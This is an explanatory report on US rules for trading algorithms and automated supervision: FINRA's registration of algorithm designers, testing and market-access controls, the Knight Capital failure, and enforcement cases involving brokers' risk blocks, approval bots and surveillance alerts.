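FINRA published the proposal in March 2015 as one of seven initiatives on automated trading and the structure of the stock market. It received six comment letters, including ones from IEX, which ran a trading venue; Susquehanna International Group, a trading firm; and the FIA Principal Traders Group (FIA PTG), an association of firms that trade their own capital. FIA PTG (2015) supported the proposal's overall objective and asked FINRA to clarify its scope.

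FINRA attributed only one change in the rule's text to a comment, which came from IEX. The proposal covered anyone responsible for "supervising or directing" the design work, which could have included every manager above the lead developer. FINRA had already said in the 2015 notice that a chief technology officer who was not involved in the day-to-day supervision would not have to register. IEX asked FINRA to put this limit in the rule itself, and FINRA added the words "day-to-day". IEX also asked about routers that break up orders, and FINRA confirmed that the rule covers them.

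FIA PTG proposed widening the rule to cover "automated trading functionality", arguing that partly automated strategies can cause the same problems as fully automated ones. FINRA declined, preferring to start with a narrower scope and consider widening it after gaining some experience. It did add two kinds of strategy to its list of covered systems: hedging or loss-limit strategies, and strategies based on moving reference prices. FIA PTG had mentioned both in its letter, though FINRA did not attribute the additions to FIA PTG.

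FINRA also became slightly more cautious about exempting junior developers. In 2015 it wrote that people working under the lead developer would not have to register. In the 2016 filing it said this applied only if they were neither primarily responsible for the work nor supervising others on it. A junior job title therefore does not exempt someone who in practice runs the project.

The SEC published FINRA's filing on February 24, 2016, and received one comment, from the Association of Registration Management. The association supported the rule but asked for more detail on the definition and enough time for firms to identify who had to register. The SEC (2016) approved the rule on April 7. It cited FINRA's examples of covered systems and said it expected FINRA to give more detailed guidance when the rule was put in place. FINRA had to start the requirement within 300 days of approval, and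 it took effect after 298 days.

### A worked example

A hypothetical trading firm builds an algorithm that buys an exchange-traded fund when the fund is cheap compared with the shares it holds, and sells those shares at the same time. The head trader devises the strategy. A lead developer turns it into a program with the help of two junior coders, and a tester checks that the program connects properly to the firm's other systems. The firm also uses an algorithm from an outside vendor to split its larger orders.

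| Person | Must they register as a Securities Trader? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Head trader | Yes | Primarily responsible for the design; may already be registered because of other trading work |
| Lead developer | Yes | Primarily responsible for the development, and directs the coders every day |
| Two junior coders | No | They write code to the lead developer's instructions and supervise nobody |
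| Tester | No | FINRA generally does not count integration and connection tests as design or development |
| Vendor's engineers | No | They are not associated persons of the firm |

The first three rows closely follow FINRA's illustration in the 2016 notice. The answers depend on what people do, so they can change during a project. Suppose the lead developer goes on leave and a junior coder takes charge of rewriting the rule that determines when to trade. This is a significant modification, and the coder is now primarily responsible for it. The firm must register the coder before the work starts or put a registered person in charge.

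Anyone responsible for monitoring or reviewing the algorithm's performance must register as a Securities Trader, so the tester would have to register if they took over that job once the algorithm is trading. FINRA's Rule 1220 also has a separate category, Operations Professional, for certain senior managers, and people they designate, who approve the business requirements for trading systems or confirm that the systems meet them. A test manager with that authority may have to register even though the tester does not.

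Once the lead developer registers, the firm must assign them a suitably registered supervisor under Rule 3110. If the developer reports to a chief technology officer who is not registered, FINRA does not require the firm to change that reporting line. The firm can assign the head trader, or a Securities Trader Principal on the trading side, to supervise the developer's work on algorithms, while the chief technology officer remains their ordinary manager. Another registered person can supervise more general matters, such as the developer's business activities outside the firm, as long as the firm documents who supervises what.

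The rule's most useful side effect may be the formal link it creates between the technology department and the people responsible for trading, a link many firms may not have had.

What the firm must do about the vendor's algorithm depends on how it obtained it:

| Arrangement | Who at the firm must be a Securities Trader |
|---|---|
| The firm buys a finished algorithm and leaves it alone | The person responsible for monitoring or reviewing its performance |
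| The firm buys a finished algorithm and changes its strategy | That person, and the person primarily responsible for the change |
| The firm commissions an algorithm | The person who monitors it, and the person who directs the vendor's design or development work |

One person can fill more than one of these roles. According to a law firm's table in the National Law Review, if one employee both designs and codes a significant change to a purchased algorithm, only that employee has to register for the change.

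FINRA wanted someone who understands both the strategy and the code to judge whether a trading algorithm complies with the rules. But when a firm buys a finished algorithm, none of the vendor's designers has to have passed the examination, and the employee who monitors it may never see the code. FINRA holds the firm responsible for what the algorithm does and says it needs robust supervisory procedures before and after the algorithm starts trading. This is correct as a matter of liability, but it doesn't ensure that anyone at the firm understands both the strategy and the code.

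### Objections and replies

Susquehanna, the proposal's firmest critic, said the plan "would create more problems than it seeks to remedy" (Zagger, 2015, *FINRA's Plan For Algorithmic Developers Gets Mixed Reviews*). It expected registration to deter well-qualified developers from working on algorithms at FINRA member firms. Less qualified people would then do the work, which could make markets less stable. FIA PTG argued more mildly that a registration requirement makes hiring and retention harder when it is not reasonably related to a professional's role, but that giving firms discretion over whom to register would reduce the harm.

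FINRA accepted in its filing that the rule might discourage some developers, but said it had limited the requirement to people with primary responsibility, left out support staff, and let firms identify the individuals themselves. It rejected FIA PTG's request to exempt whole job categories, such as researchers and infrastructure developers, because registration depends on the work a person does on an algorithm. Neither side had figures, so any estimate of the effect is a guess, but one extra examination seems unlikely to drive many engineers out of a well-paid industry.

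The cost to firms was just as uncertain. FINRA had asked how many firms and people the rule would affect and what compliance would cost, but received no estimates. It wrote that it could not accurately estimate the number of people itself, though anecdotal information suggested that the number was significant at some firms. It expected most of the cost to come from registration and continuing education. FINRA went ahead because it judged that algorithms had become so important that their designers needed to know the rules, but it had not calculated that the benefits would exceed the costs.

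The strongest objection is that the Series 57 examination tests knowledge of trading rules, and neither of its two parts covers designing or testing software. A developer can pass it and still write code that sends the same order a thousand times. FIA PTG asked FINRA to accept other examinations, such as the Series 7 for general securities representatives, but those would not have tested software skill either. FINRA considered creating a new examination but decided that the existing one for traders was the best fit "at this time". In its approval order, the SEC noted that designers would have to meet the same minimum standard of knowledge as traditional traders, and wrote that better education might reduce the misconduct FINRA had identified.

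Susquehanna argued that robust controls on trading systems would prevent more harm than registration. It also suggested training technology staff without registering them, or having registered colleagues chaperone them. FINRA agreed that controls are critical but pointed out that an algorithm can run without malfunctioning and still break the law if its designer did not build in the legal constraints. FINRA did not consider in-house training an adequate substitute for registration.

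Knowing the short-sale rules helps a developer see that a trading program must mark its orders correctly, but only competent programming and testing will show whether it does. The registration rule covers the developer's knowledge of the rules and leaves programming and testing to other requirements.

Registration also makes particular people responsible for software, which is usually the work of a team. Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, suggested focusing on the firms with the greatest potential effect on the market instead of on individuals. FINRA replied that everyone covered by a registration category should be appropriately qualified. It expected registered designers' competence to influence the people working under them.

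The rule does not make a registered designer automatically liable for every fault in an algorithm, and a firm can register several people for the same algorithm. FINRA could already discipline an unregistered developer who was an associated person. A firm has some freedom in deciding who is "primarily" responsible, so it might register whoever is easiest to spare for the qualification exam. If that person has no real authority over the algorithm, the firm has not complied with the rule, but an examiner would have to check more than the organization chart to find out.

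Lin also proposed making new rules temporary or running them as pilots, because technology changes quickly. FINRA refused in this case, saying that it regularly reviews the content of its examinations and continuing education. Those reviews keep the test current but don't by themselves show whether requiring it was a good idea.

### Evidence of the rule's effect

There appears to be no published study of whether the rule has reduced misconduct or malfunctions by algorithms, or of how many developers have left or avoided member firms because of it. Such a study would be difficult because FINRA started without an estimate of how many people the rule would cover. Designers also share a registration category with ordinary traders, so the number of Securities Traders does not show how many design algorithms. The requirement applied to every member firm from the same day, so there is no obvious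 comparison group.

Later industry comments are weak evidence that firms can tolerate the rule. When FINRA invited suggestions for modernizing its requirements in 2025, FIA PTG (2025) did not ask for an end to the registration of designers. It wrote that automation had made it less clear which roles require registration, and asked FINRA to confirm that the Securities Trader category excludes technology support, such as switching automated quoting programs on and off, troubleshooting and reconciliation. So eight years after the rule took effect, trading firms were still unsure how to distinguish supporting an automated system from trading with it.

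A proposal from SIFMA (2025), the main trade association for US brokers and investment banks, could have a larger effect. SIFMA asked for a narrower definition of "associated person" that would exclude operational support staff who have no direct contact with customers, and for guidance on when a third party counts as an associated person. The registration of designers depends on that definition. A developer who builds algorithms for the firm's own trading may never deal with a customer, so the narrower definition could exclude that developer if the work counted as "operational support". FINRA's October 2026 agenda listed no proposal to change the definition or the Securities Trader category.

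## Testing, limits and shut-off controls for trading algorithms

Two documents address how firms test their algorithms and stop faulty orders, which the registration rule does not cover. FINRA's *Equity Trading Initiatives* (2015), usually called Regulatory Notice 15-09, advises firms on how to build, test, monitor and stop trading algorithms. The notice is largely advice, but the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, is binding. It requires brokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reach a market, and most of its specific requirements concern this last point at which a broker can still stop an order.

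### How much of Notice 15-09 is binding

FINRA based the notice largely on problems its staff had found at particular firms. FINRA's web page *Algorithmic Trading* lists a July 2013 targeted examination of how firms developed and controlled their algorithms. Several investigations ended in settlements, some with firms that had lacked proper controls over how their staff created, changed, used and tested algorithms.

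The notice's one requirement for algorithms in general is that firms "must have appropriate policies and procedures in place to review and test" them, from development through to monitoring in live trading. This is FINRA's reading of the duty to supervise in Rule 3110, so a firm that ran an algorithm with no testing policy would probably be violating that rule. The notice also says that firms "should" do a few broad things, such as reviewing their trading activity as a whole, and "should consider" about 30 specific practices. A firm can leave out any one of these practices if it has another reasonable way to control the risk. FINRA points out that adopting all of them does not guarantee compliance.

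The SEC has a more demanding technology rule, Regulation SCI, which requires comprehensive policies and testing for certain systems. But as adopted in 2014, it applies mainly to exchanges, other self-regulatory organizations and alternative trading systems (privately run trading venues), not to brokers' algorithms.

### From the idea to the first live order

The notice groups its practices into five areas: risk assessment, software development, testing, trading systems and compliance. The algorithm from the registration example, which trades an exchange-traded fund against the shares the fund holds, would go through the first three before placing a live order.

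The firm assesses the risk that the new strategy adds to everything else it runs. The fund algorithm might be harmless alone but trade against another of the firm's algorithms, or double a position that another desk already holds. FINRA suggests a committee from several departments, including control and support staff from outside trading. It does not say what records the committee should keep, though minutes listing each risk and who agreed to deal with it would be useful later. Committees can also blur responsibility, since the members share the blame for a bad decision. In a footnote to the notice, FINRA warns that a committee should not replace oversight by suitably registered staff.

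In the notice, FINRA suggests that firms use a change-management process during development to track new code and material changes to old code. Under this process, someone reviews the test results and approves each change, with more approvals for larger changes, and the firm validates the code more than once before using it. Someone also monitors whether developers follow the process, which is most likely to break down when a trader wants an urgent fix shortly before the market opens.

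At this stage, the firm should archive versions of the code and write a short description of what the algorithm is for. The description lets supervisors, compliance staff and regulators understand the algorithm without first reading the code. For the fund algorithm, it might read: "Trades when the price gap exceeds 0.3%, holds at most $5 million, and closes all positions by the end of the day." A supervisor who finds the algorithm holding $40 million overnight then knows that something is wrong. The description is also some help to an employee who monitors a purchased algorithm. It becomes misleading if the firm changes the strategy without updating the text.

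FINRA calls testing before launch "an essential component" of effective policies, but again only suggests how to do it. Under its suggestions, people who did not write the code would test it in an environment separate from live trading. They would check that its main parts work as intended, that its data are accurate and, as far as practicable, that it can cope with fast or falling markets. They would record the tests, the results and the fixes for any significant defects. The firm would also periodically check that the tests are adequate, because a test shows only how a program behaves in the conditions and on the machines chosen for it.

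Where feasible, the firm then launches the algorithm as a small pilot and expands it only as it reviews the results. The fund algorithm might trade 100 shares at a time for its first two weeks, while someone watches its account in real time. A pilot limits the cost of a mistake but may miss problems that appear only at full size, such as the algorithm's own orders moving the price.

### Live trading, shut-off and retirement

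FINRA says firms should review an algorithm's trading once it is live. Its suggested controls include alerts for unintended results, limits on the number of messages an algorithm can send, and reconciliation, such as comparing the trades the algorithm has recorded with those the exchange reports. The notice also recommends watching for "order looping", in which a system's output keeps triggering more orders. Firms should consider logging significant system problems, recording and periodically reviewing the settings of their risk controls, and limiting traders' ability to override those controls.

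In the notice, FINRA suggests that firms provide a way to disable an algorithm, or the platform it runs on, quickly and "with a minimal number of steps". FINRA lists this practice under software development, which makes sense because a firm has to build the switch before it needs it. The notice does not specify who may use the switch or what should trigger it.

If the fund algorithm has bought the fund but not yet sold the matching shares, stopping it leaves the firm exposed to a fall in the market. Its earlier orders may also still be waiting at an exchange. The firm has to decide beforehand whether the shut-off switch cancels those orders and who closes the remaining position.

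Compliance staff look for problems that can't be seen by checking each algorithm separately. Suppose one of the firm's programs offers 500 shares at $50 and another buys them. Each order looks normal, but the firm has traded with itself, and the public record shows a sale in which the shares kept the same owner. Supplementary material to FINRA's Rule 5210 requires firms to have policies and procedures reasonably designed to review their trading for a pattern of such self-trades from one algorithm or desk, or from related ones, and to prevent it. FINRA generally treats accidental self-trades between unrelated strategies as genuine.

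The notice suggests using tools that monitor algorithms in combination, and evaluating those tools periodically. It also recommends training, adequate staffing and regular communication between compliance staff and algorithm developers. If developers change a strategy without telling compliance, the alerts may still be set up to detect the old strategy's problems.

FINRA suggests archiving old versions of code, but none of the 30 or so practices it lists is to remove a retired algorithm from a firm's live machines. This omission is surprising because a forgotten program had caused one of the worst trading failures in US history less than three years earlier.

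### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, and most of it took effect on July 14, 2011. It covers brokers that trade on an exchange or an alternative trading system, for customers or for themselves. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) makes clear that the rule also covers brokers that give customers direct or "sponsored" access, in which the customer sends orders to the market under the broker's identifier. These brokers therefore have to guard against errors in software they do not own.

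The text of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. They must:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- reject orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, one by one or over a short period, or that appear to be duplicates;
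- block orders that do not meet legal conditions for entry, or that come from someone who may not trade the security;
- restrict the trading systems to people and accounts the broker has approved;
- send reports of completed trades immediately to the staff who monitor trading.

Suppose a customer's algorithm is buying a stock that last sold for $20. The broker limits each buy order to 3,000 shares and to a price no more than 5% above the last sale, or $21. It also limits the customer to five identical orders per second and to $1 million in total positions and open orders, of which the customer has already used $890,000.

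| Order to buy | Result | Customer's total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 shares at $20.10 | Passes | $930,200 |
| 300 shares at $201.00, a misplaced decimal point | Blocked: price is above $21 | $930,200 |
| 3,200 shares at $20.10 | Blocked: more than 3,000 shares | $930,200 |
| 100 shares at $20.10, six times in one second | Five pass; the control blocks the sixth as a likely duplicate | $940,250 |
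| 3,000 shares at $20.10 | Blocked: total would reach $1,000,550 | $940,250 |

The rule leaves these numbers to the broker, and a bad choice can make a control useless. A price limit also does not work on a *market order*, which has no limit price to check because it accepts whatever price is available. FINRA's *Market Access Controls* warns that a firm relying on that check alone may be at risk from large market orders. The broker needs a second check on these orders, such as one that compares their size with the stock's usual daily volume.

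All the blocks in the table are *hard blocks*, which reject the order automatically. Many firms also use *soft blocks*, which pause the order until a person releases or rejects it. A soft block suits an order that is unusual but may be deliberate, such as a pension fund's very large purchase. Its effectiveness depends on the reviewer's judgment, and the reviewer may be under pressure from a customer asking why the order has not gone through.

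### Why the checks need no understanding of the strategy

Every check in the example compares a number from the order, or a running total, with a number the broker set beforehand. The checks do not depend on why the algorithm orders 2,000 shares, and they would work the same way for an order from a human trader, a simple formula or an AI agent. The broker can therefore limit a strategy that its staff could not have written or that a customer keeps secret.

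Keeping these checks outside the strategy's own code has practical advantages. If one program chooses the orders and checks them, a single bug can disrupt both jobs. A strategy also normally tracks only its own trading. Three algorithms that each stay within a $400,000 limit can together reach $1.2 million, which would exceed a firm-wide limit of $1 million. The Market Access Rule requires thresholds "in the aggregate" for each customer and for the broker, so some other part of the system has to add up the totals. The rule does not require the checks to run in a separate program, but it would be hard to meet the aggregate requirement with checks inside each strategy.

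These simple checks miss many problems. An algorithm that repeatedly buys 100 shares at $20.10 and sells them at $20.00 could stay within all four limits and lose money all day. A series of ordinary-looking orders can also add up to manipulation. Firms need to monitor completed trades to catch such problems, so the rule requires immediate reports to surveillance staff.

### Control, review and certification

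The broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control", because a credit limit would not constrain a customer who could raise it. The Code of Federal Regulations allows one exception, which lets a broker assign specific regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker or dealer and knows more than the broker about the person behind the order. The broker must first carry out thorough due diligence and must assign the checks by written contract. The broker cannot hand over the credit, price and size checks, and it remains responsible for the whole system. SEC staff have added that the customer must not be trading for its own account, according to the National Law Review.

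The same staff guidance permits brokers to use risk-control tools from independent vendors. But FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of its annual oversight report for 2026, describes firms that did not understand how their vendors' controls worked. Other firms had no part in setting the financial thresholds for their orders and left this to an exchange or alternative trading system, although firms have to choose these limits themselves.

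The broker must review the effectiveness of the controls at least once a year, following written procedures, and document the review. The chief executive must then certify that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the review took place. This certification is stronger than the general one under FINRA's Rule 3130, in which the chief executive certifies only that the firm has processes for compliance.

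### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a brokerage firm that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its order router sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

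The router, called SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into "child" orders for different trading venues. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. While Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If used after that, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders after the parent order was complete, but the fault went unnoticed because the function was not in use.

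In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new retail-order program at the New York Stock Exchange. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the old function's flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order that told the router which function to run. Knight installed the new code in stages beginning on July 27. A technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers, and no second person checked. The flag still started Power Peg on that server instead of the new function, which it started on the other seven.

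The first warnings came on the morning of August 1. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

Seven servers then worked correctly. The eighth sent child orders continuously, even after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the completed orders, but SMARS did not receive that information. The router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 trades a second.

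Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it was coming from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers also still contained Power Peg, and new orders carrying the flag then activated it there.

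By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and held short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have. Knight had also failed to mark its short sales or arrange to borrow the shares. The registration rule was later meant to make designers aware of both requirements, but knowing them better would not have helped here, because no designer had intended these sales.

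| What failed | The missing control | Closest suggestion in Notice 15-09 |
|---|---|---|
| One server did not get the new code | A written procedure for a second person to check the installation | Change management and more than one validation |
| Power Peg was still on live servers and no longer worked properly | Retesting after the 2005 change, and safeguards for unused code | Testing of changed code; nothing on removing retired code |
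| Staff ignored 97 emails | A procedure to make these messages part of system monitoring | Alerts that quickly identify unintended results |
| SMARS kept sending orders for completed purchases and sales | A check comparing orders leaving the router with those entering it | Limits on outgoing messages and checks for order looping |
| Positions grew far beyond the firm's limits | A firm-wide capital threshold that automatically blocks orders | Controls on the firm's combined activity |
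| Staff made the problem worse while the router was still trading | Clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | A quick way to disable an algorithm or platform |

Knight had controls, but most of them checked orders before they reached SMARS. The 212 parent orders were fine, and the error began after those checks. A control on orders leaving the router would have needed only to compare the shares already bought with the number the customer wanted. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, the next child order must be wrong. Knight had a price limit that carried over to child orders, but it did not apply to orders like these 212, which arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

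The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after trades had happened. It did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's compliance reviews had not found these weaknesses. When the Market Access Rule took effect, the firm mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. After a trading desk mistakenly used test data in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed that fault but did not examine its controls against erroneous orders more broadly. Its chief executive's certificate was also defective, because the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with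 the rule instead of certifying that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error.

The SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013). The fine was under 3% of Knight's loss. The risk of such a loss already gave Knight a far stronger financial reason to prevent the failure, so the threat of a larger fine alone probably would not have prevented it.

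FINRA did not bring this case, although Knight was a member, and Notice 15-09 came 17 months after the SEC's order. The rule does not mention installing code, disused programs or emergency instructions for staff, but the SEC found that Knight's failures in all three areas violated the rule's general duty to manage the risks of market access. A firm that ignores the notice's suggestions on these areas therefore risks a penalty, because the SEC has already penalized Knight for inadequate controls in the same areas.

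### Enforcement in recent cases

Knight lacked the control it needed. In FINRA's case against GTS Securities, which had settled by May 2024, the firm had a working control, but its staff turned it off.

According to FX News Group's *FINRA fines GTS Securities for failing to prevent entry of erroneous orders*, GTS changed its trading software before the market opened on October 23, 2019. Three of its algorithms used orders that the exchange keeps repricing to stay a set distance from the best quotes. The change removed the instruction that identified these orders, so they went out as ordinary orders at prices far from the market. A hard price block rejected them and sent alerts.

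Staff concluded that the block was malfunctioning and disabled it for the three algorithms. GTS then sent 635 faulty orders to the market, and 348 of them traded in full or in part, for a total of more than $1.5 million. The firm noticed the problem and stopped the remaining orders.

FINRA found that GTS had no written policy on when staff could override or disable a risk control, and that it did not improve its procedures until January 2022. FINRA also considered the price limit too loose. The limit allowed ordinary orders from these algorithms to be priced up to 50% away from the reference price, far beyond the levels at which exchanges review trades as obvious errors, and GTS had no reasonable explanation for the figure. FINRA cited the Market Access Rule and Rule 3110. GTS agreed to a censure and a $100,000 fine, half payable to the Nasdaq exchange.

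In *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Mismanaging Order Algorithms*, the lawyer Glen Barrentine thinks adequate testing of the software change would probably have prevented the case, and written rules on overrides would probably have led the staff to a different decision. The second point seems more useful for other firms, because tests will sometimes miss a fault, and then the block is the only protection left. Anyone who believes the block is broken needs to prove it before switching it off, preferably to someone who is not waiting for the orders to go through.

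FINRA has also penalized firms for poor limits without describing any major accident. In April 2024 it fined Flow Traders for capital thresholds that were too high to limit its exposure meaningfully, according to Global Relay's *FINRA disciplinary action update 2024/15* (2024). FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA and NYSE American Charges for Market Access Failures* describes another settlement, in which some of a firm's limits on order size were as high as 5,000% of previous trading volume, so an order could reach 50 times that volume without triggering them.

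Morgan Stanley agreed to a larger fine, $1 million, over controls it used from August 2019 to June 2023. According to FX News Group's *Morgan Stanley to pay $1M fine for alleged violations of FINRA rules*, the firm had not documented why many of its thresholds were reasonable. It relied on soft blocks, and its procedures required staff to review each paused order but not to record why they released it. FINRA's objection is sensible, because without a recorded reason nobody can later tell whether staff considered an order carefully before releasing it.

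These cases give firms a practical benchmark that the Market Access Rule does not provide. FINRA compared the price limits at GTS and Morgan Stanley with the exchanges' guidelines for "clearly erroneous" trades. The Nasdaq Texas exchange did the same in a 2026 case against TD Securities. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* reports that the firm allowed a 5% price difference on stocks above $50, where the exchange's guideline was 3%, and gave no reasonable explanation. A broker can probably set a wider limit for some stocks, but it should write down its reasons before any examination.

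The exchange also faulted TD Securities because, until July 2025, it had no adequate system to document and review traders' overrides of soft blocks, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. FINRA now recommends that firms have written steps for handling an order paused by a soft block, record the reason for each release, and have a separate supervisor review those reasons. It also recommends that firms check whether temporarily raised credit limits return to their old values, since some firms had no adequate procedures to ensure this.

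## Cases in which software did the supervisor's work

People had to supervise Knight's router and GTS's algorithms, but firms also use software for supervisory work, such as approving customers' accounts, flagging suspicious trades and picking out messages that may be complaints. FINRA's rules assign these tasks to the firm, and in some cases to a registered principal.

A faulty surveillance program can be harder to notice than a faulty trading algorithm, which usually causes losses or strange prices. The program may simply produce no alerts, as it would if staff and customers were behaving well. IFP Securities, a brokerage firm, relied on an automated system to select transactions for review when it supervised recommendations of certain funds. According to FINRA, that system failed to generate alerts from November 2022 to November 2025, and IFP had no other system in place. The firm paid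 a $100,000 fine.

Most of what FINRA has said about particular failures of this kind comes from settlements. A firm that settles neither admits nor denies the findings, and its settlement sets no precedent for other firms, but it shows which arrangements FINRA called unreasonable.

### Account approval at Robinhood

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, usually 100 shares, at a fixed price by a certain date. Buyers can lose everything they paid, and some sellers can lose far more than they received. FINRA's Rule 2360 therefore requires a firm to find out the essential facts about a customer, including age, income, net worth, investment objectives and experience, before approving an account for options. A qualified principal must then "specifically approve or disapprove" the account in writing.

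Robinhood, an app-based broker, relied on algorithms it called "option account approval bots" to approve customers for options trading. In a 2021 settlement, FINRA found that the firm had failed to exercise due diligence in these approvals since it began offering options in December 2017. Principals had only limited oversight of the bots, which often approved customers whose answers were inconsistent or illogical. Thousands of approved customers did not meet Robinhood's own criteria or had red flags on their accounts.

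FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million, and the firm agreed to repay 2,832 customers a total of just over $12.5 million, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Robinhood’s $70 Million FINRA Penalty* (2021). The settlement covered many other violations, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost of a badly designed bot. More than $7 million of the restitution, for example, was for losses caused by misstatements to customers, a separate finding.

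FINRA's finding on the bots was about due diligence, and Robinhood could have violated the same rule by using human clerks who accepted every answer they were given. Faegre Drinker, however, drew two main lessons from the case, one of which was the danger of "an overreliance on technology" without sufficient safeguards.

### Account approval at Webull

Two years later FINRA settled a similar case with Webull, another app-based broker. FINRA's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent No. 2021070581401* (2023) describes how Webull's approval system failed between December 2019 and July 2021. Webull's written procedures required a registered options principal to decide whether each customer could trade options. In practice an automated system made the decision using only the customer's latest questionnaire, without comparing the answers with earlier ones or checking for earlier rejections.

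Webull required at least three years' experience of trading options for "level 3" authority, which let customers trade combinations of options called spreads. Three of the customers it approved had these histories:

| Customer | Rejected applications | Approved application |
|---|---|---|
| Applied on his 18th birthday | One, claiming 1–2 years' experience | Two days later, claiming more than 5 years |
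| Aged 19 | Five in a week, each claiming 1–2 years | Immediately after the fifth rejection, claiming more than 5 years |
| Age not given | Two claiming no experience, then one the next day claiming 1–2 years | Two days after the last rejection, claiming more than 5 years |

Webull approved more than 2,500 customers under 21 for level 3 options trading, which required three years of experience. FINRA reasoned that none of them could have had that experience, since customers must be 18 to open a brokerage account. Only a small number of all the customers Webull wrongly approved traded options at a level for which they were ineligible.

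The system also had a programming error. For about a year, it approved accounts for level 1, the most basic level, even when customers reported no investment experience, which should have disqualified them. It approved more than 9,000 ineligible accounts before the firm noticed. Testing the system with one made-up application from a customer with no experience would have exposed the error.

Principals did check some accounts by hand, but fewer than 100 a month, even in months when the system approved tens or hundreds of thousands. A sample that small is a weak check, but it can still find errors. If Webull had approved 300,000 accounts every month, 750 of them wrongly, a random sample of 100 a month would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one wrongly approved account within a year. A principal would still have had to compare the customer's answers with the firm's criteria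 to notice the error.

In May 2021 Webull introduced an "Options Approval Check Tool" to review accounts it had already approved. FINRA found that the firm used it only to verify that the approval system was working as intended. Such a test can catch programming errors but not design flaws. The system was not designed to compare a customer's age with their claimed experience, so a 19-year-old claiming more than five years' experience would pass both the system and the check.

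Webull agreed to a $3 million fine, which also covered its handling of complaints. A senior manager registered as a principal had to certify that the firm had fixed the problems. From August 2021, Webull limited how often customers could reapply and how much they could increase their claimed experience, and strengthened its checks on customers under 25.

### Trading alerts with the wrong settings

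TradingBlock, an online options broker with about 20 registered representatives, used an automated platform to look for manipulation, including *spoofing*. A spoofer places orders without intending to trade, to lure other people into trading at a price that is better for the spoofer. Suppose the most anyone is offering to pay for an option is $1.00 per share. A customer who wants to sell enters a fake order to buy at $1.40, and other traders raise their bids to match it. The customer sells to them at $1.40 and cancels the fake order, making an extra $40 on a contract for 100 shares.

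TradingBlock's spoofing alert went off only if a customer canceled the fake order within seconds of the genuine trade. But in thinly traded options, an order can go unfilled for minutes, so a spoofer doesn't need to cancel quickly. One customer waited minutes to cancel and never triggered the alert, according to FINRA's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent No. 2023077078301*, the firm's June 2026 settlement. In January and February 2022 alone, the customer spoofed on at least 21 days and made more than $1 million. TradingBlock had no other alert or procedure for spoofing in thinly traded securities, although some of its customers traded them.

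TradingBlock had also built a program that canceled potential wash sales, which are trades with the same party on both sides. But the firm had no procedure for checking whether the same customer kept attempting them.

TradingBlock paid a $210,000 fine. FINRA based the case on Rule 3310, its anti-money-laundering rule, instead of Rule 3110. Rule 3310 requires policies that can reasonably be expected to detect suspicious transactions, so FINRA had to assess the alert's design in much the same way as it would under Rule 3110.

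Other firms have chosen settings that were just as unsuitable. FINRA's August list of disciplinary actions (2026) describes an alert at Outset Global Trading that was meant to find customers who dominated the market in a security. It went off only if one customer's trading reached half of the security's average daily volume. In a stock that normally trades 10,000 shares a day, a customer could trade 4,900 shares every day without triggering it. Outset's surveillance also left out all options trades until December 2025.

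FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails* describes a firm whose spoofing alerts excluded any order entered more than one minute before the trade it was supposed to influence. The firm had bought its surveillance system from a vendor, but FINRA still held the firm responsible for setting the alerts too narrowly.

None of these faults was hard to find. A firm could run past trades through the system, add examples of the manipulation it wants to catch, and check which examples trigger an alert. TradingBlock would have needed to include thinly traded options, because a test using only heavily traded stocks could have missed the problem with its setting.

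### Alerts that nobody investigated

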